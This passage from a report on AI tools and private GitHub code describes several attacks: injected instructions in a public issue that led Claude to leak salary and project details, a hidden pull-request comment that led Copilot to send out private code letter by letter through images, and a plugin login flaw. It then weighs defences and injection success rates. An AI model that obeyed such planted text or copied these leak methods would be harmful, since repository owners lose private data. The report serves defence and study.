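He mainly recommended that ChatGPT stop calling sensitive tools automatically once a conversation contained untrusted text. This would require the software to track where text came from and would not depend on the model recognising an attack. He added that it would not prevent every unwanted action, because a model can also call a tool by mistake, as ChatGPT seems to have done when it opened the Reddit user's GitHub issue.

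## Later attacks on private GitHub code and the defences now in use

Researchers later found three other ways to reach private GitHub code through AI tools. Two were indirect prompt injections, like Rehberger's attack on Chat with Code. The third was an ordinary login flaw in a ChatGPT plugin called AskTheCode.

### AskTheCode

AskTheCode answered questions about a user's GitHub repositories. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes how the security research team Salt Labs used AskTheCode to read a private file in a test victim's account.

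When a user installed the AskTheCode plugin, it created an account for them on its own site and stored their GitHub credentials there. ChatGPT then received a code from a server run by PluginLab, whose framework the plugin used. The code worked like a password for the account. The server didn't check who was requesting a code, so an attacker who knew a victim's email address could get the victim's code. The attacker could then connect their own ChatGPT to the victim's account and ask it to list the victim's private repositories.

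The attack used no hostile text and didn't require the victim to click anything. The attacker could skip ChatGPT and send requests straight to the plugin. Because the victim's ChatGPT took no part, a confirmation step there would not have helped.

Salt Labs reported the flaw in September 2023. PluginLab fixed it and said it had found no sign of compromised user data. The fix also protected dozens of other plugins that used PluginLab's framework. Carmel published the findings on 13 March 2024, six days before OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations. Checking who was requesting the code was enough to close this flaw, but prompt injection still has no complete fix.

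Carmel also reports a flaw in ChatGPT itself that resembled cross-site request forgery. ChatGPT did not check that the user had started a plugin's installation, so a victim who clicked an attacker's link could install the attacker's plugin and send it their messages.

Ordinary software flaws still put GitHub accounts at risk. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026) describes one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An attacker could hide a command in the name of a branch (a separate line of work within a repository), which Codex could then run, exposing the user's GitHub token.

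### The GitHub MCP attack

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. GitHub offers an MCP server, a program that lets an AI agent read and change a user's repositories.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack through this server. The researchers set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. Anyone can open an issue in a public repository, so they opened one containing instructions for an agent. Then, as the account's owner, they asked the Claude Desktop app to look at the game's issues.

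Claude 4 Opus, then a new model that Invariant Labs considered highly secure, read the issue and followed the instructions. It put information from the private repositories in a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository, where anyone could read it. The information included the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* reproduces the text of the issue, which looked like a note from an admirer. The writer praises the project, regrets that its author is not better known and asks for more about the author in the README.

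Rehberger had suspected in 2023 that a single plugin could both bring in an injection and carry it out, and GitHub's MCP server did both. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. He had worried that users would create it by combining several MCP servers, but GitHub's server had all three on its own.

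The server carried out the agent's requests with the owner's authority, as designed. The attack did not depend on a bug in the server, as Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also points out. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, and Willison wrote that he did not know the best fix.

In August, GitHub (2025) announced a partial defence that scans the data agents exchange with public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. It probably would not have stopped this leak, because a salary or a plan to move doesn't look like a token.

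### CamoLeak

In June 2025, a researcher at Legit Security found a way to make GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant built into GitHub, leak private code. The company's *CamoLeak* describes the method.

The researcher put instructions in a hidden comment in a pull request's description. GitHub supports such comments and does not display them on the page, but Copilot still read them. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, it followed the instructions with that user's permissions, which covered their private repositories.

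Getting the stolen text out was harder because GitHub loads outside images only from addresses it has signed in advance, through a proxy called Camo. Copilot therefore could not put stolen text into a new image address. Instead, the researcher prepared a signed address for each letter and symbol and had Copilot spell out the text as a row of invisible images. The order in which the image requests reached the researcher's server revealed the text. Rehberger had used a similar method against OpenAI's image check in December 2023.

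In the demonstration, Copilot leaked the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. The researcher also had it search the victim's code for a key to Amazon's cloud service and send out the result.

GitHub fixed the leak by 14 August by disabling images in Copilot Chat completely. The attack became public on 8 October, according to the OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). The fix was simpler than OpenAI's address check and left attackers less to work around, but it only stopped leaks through images. The researcher had also made Copilot recommend a malicious software package, which disabling images would not prevent.

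| Case | Source of the hostile text | Authority used | What was exposed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with Code | A web page | The user's, through ChatGPT | Private repositories, by making them public | OpenAI removed the plugin |
| AskTheCode | None | The victim's, through a stolen code | Files in private repositories | PluginLab fixed the login |
| GitHub MCP | An issue in a public repository | The user's, through Claude | Private information, in a public pull request | GitHub later added a scan for secrets |
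| CamoLeak | A hidden comment in a pull request | The user's, through Copilot | Private code and a security flaw, through images | GitHub disabled images |

### User confirmation

A confirmation step like the one Zapier added could have stopped the attack on Chat with Code. The user had only asked ChatGPT to read a web page, so a request to confirm making a repository public would have looked wrong. A vaguer request to confirm using Chat with Code would have been easier to approve by mistake.

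The GitHub MCP attack shows how approval prompts can lose their effect. Claude Desktop asked for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. They have a good reason to do so, because an agent may make many harmless calls before a harmful one.

CamoLeak involved no obvious action for the user to approve. Copilot read files the user had permission to see, then displayed an answer. GitHub could have caught the leak only by asking for approval before Copilot read private code or loaded an image, and users would soon have tired of those requests too.

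### Narrow permissions

Read-only access would have stopped the 2023 attack even if ChatGPT had followed every injected instruction, because making a repository public requires more than read access. Restricting the plugin to selected repositories would have limited the damage, but the attack could still have published those repositories.

Chat with Code's users probably did not have a read-only option. GitHub Apps, an alternative to OAuth apps, have separate permissions for code, issues and pull requests. In its current guidance for GitHub Enterprise, OpenAI recommends read-only permissions for searching and asking questions about code, and write permissions only for tasks that need them.

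Read-only access does not prevent theft, since CamoLeak needed only read access to private code. The GitHub MCP attack also needed write access, but only to a public repository, where an owner might reasonably want an agent's help.

Invariant Labs proposed a stricter rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. It would have stopped the GitHub MCP attack, in which Claude had to move from the public repository to the private ones. If Chat with Code had used this rule, the attack could have published only one repository. The rule would also block ordinary programming tasks that involve several repositories.

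### Blocking tools after untrusted text

After his 2024 retest, Rehberger recommended that ChatGPT stop calling sensitive tools automatically once a conversation contained untrusted text. This rule would have stopped the 2023 attack, because the web page entered the conversation before ChatGPT called Chat with Code. The rule works even if the user isn't paying attention.

It is harder to apply within GitHub, where strangers write many of the issues and comments. A developer may want an agent to read a stranger's bug report and then fix the bug. A strict block would have prevented the GitHub MCP attack, but also that work. A softer version could ask the user for approval once untrusted text has come in, which brings back the problem of users who approve everything.

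The block also has to cover more than actions that change data. A narrower block would have missed CamoLeak, in which Copilot only read private material and displayed images.

### Separate models for reading and acting

Another defence uses one model to read untrusted text, without access to any tools, and a second model to control the tools without being shown that text.

With this design, the reading model would have summarised Rehberger's page and ChatGPT would have shown the summary to the user. The injected instructions might have distorted the summary, but they could not have reached Chat with Code, so the attack would have failed.

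The protection weakens if the acting model reads the summary, because the summary can repeat the attacker's instructions. Software can limit the reading model's output to, say, a number or a choice from a fixed list, which makes it hard to pass on an instruction. But an agent that has to fix a bug needs a description of the bug, which can contain instructions. The design therefore suits the 2023 case better than the GitHub MCP case, because the user in 2023 only wanted to read a page, while a repository owner may well want the agent to act on an issue.

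### GitHub in ChatGPT at the end of 2026

ChatGPT has plugins again, but the 2026 plugins are packages that can combine several components. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, these include skills, which are instructions for a type of task, and apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside accounts. The GitHub plugin contains an app that the user authorises on GitHub's website, where they also select the repositories it can access.

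OpenAI's pages conflict on what the app can do. *Connecting GitHub to ChatGPT*, updated in December 2026, describes it as read-only and directs users to Codex for changing code. The plugin's listing, *GitHub*, gives its capabilities as "Interactive, Write".

A forum thread, *Feature Idea*, supports the listing. A user called fruitlady asked for a way to update a repository from a chat, and another user replied that this had been possible for a month or two and posted a screenshot of a test. An OpenAI representative said they would check that the help page was updated. So ChatGPT can probably write to GitHub for at least some users. The listing mentions repositories, issues and pull requests, but not changes to a repository's visibility.

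OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out four levels of approval:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before it reads from an app or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions:** ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** ChatGPT goes ahead with low-risk actions. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them. This level applies unless another setting overrides it.
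- **Allow all actions:** ChatGPT doesn't ask. OpenAI offers this level only for some apps and accounts and warns that it carries elevated risk.

OpenAI lists changes to access, sharing or security settings among the actions that may need additional review. Making a repository public is such a change, so at the default level ChatGPT would probably ask the user first or refuse. This is a clear improvement on 2023 and goes further than the consequential-action flag for custom GPTs, which depended on how the builder labelled each operation.

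In its *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026), OpenAI goes further and promises that ChatGPT requires confirmation before any external write action. That is hard to reconcile with a default that approves low-risk actions automatically, unless OpenAI never classes a write action as low-risk. The whitepaper also describes settings that let ChatGPT ask only before important actions.

Company administrators can also turn off an app's write actions and restrict the values that ChatGPT sends to a tool. In the whitepaper's example, ChatGPT may fetch issues only from the organisation's own repositories. This keeps out text from strangers' repositories, but a stranger can still open an issue in one of the organisation's public repositories, as in the GitHub MCP attack. Codex has separate controls, so a company that restricts ChatGPT's apps has to secure Codex as well.

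ChatGPT keeps access tokens out of the model's context, which makes them harder to steal through prompt injection. This doesn't prevent confused deputy attacks, in which an attacker tricks ChatGPT into using the token on the attacker's behalf.

To guard against data theft, OpenAI relies partly on a safeguard called Safe Url. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that it is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the request. Safe Url might have stopped Rehberger's email attack, but it would not have stopped the attack on Chat with Code, because the code became public on GitHub without ChatGPT sending it anywhere.

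### OpenAI's advice on prompt injection

OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells plugin developers to "assume prompt injection and malicious inputs will reach your server". It also tells them to request only the permissions they need, check every input even if the model supplied it, and require human confirmation for irreversible operations.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* warns administrators that the company's safeguards reduce the risk but do not remove it.

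In its March 2026 post on agent design, OpenAI argues that developers should limit the harm an agent can do even when an attack succeeds. It compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps the refunds they can give because some callers will deceive them. OpenAI adds that filters for malicious text usually miss well-developed attacks. The post cites an April 2023 article by Rehberger.

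### How often injections succeed

OpenAI's recent models resist most injections in its tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports August results in which indirect injections succeeded in 3.77 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 percent against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94 percent against GPT-5.6 Luna. Direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instructions, succeeded in about 0.05 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol had resisted 97.13 percent of indirect injections, a failure rate of 2.87 percent.

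These rates are low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.77 percent chance of success, 18 attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, though, because a model may resist one text every time and often follow another. OpenAI's March post describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing.

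The measured rate also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI compared human testers with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks, in indirect injection scenarios against GPT-5.1. The humans succeeded in 13 percent and GPT-Red in 84 percent, so tests by humans alone would have made GPT-5.1 look much safer than it was.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of direct attack worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that its latest model scored above 97 percent on several tests of indirect injection in developer tools and browsing.

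*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. New attacks also continue to work. The security company PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark based on office tasks.

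The chance of a real breach also depends on what the agent can access and do, so none of these figures measures it. GPT-Red got an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. An agent with write access to a company's private repositories could do far more damage after a single successful injection.
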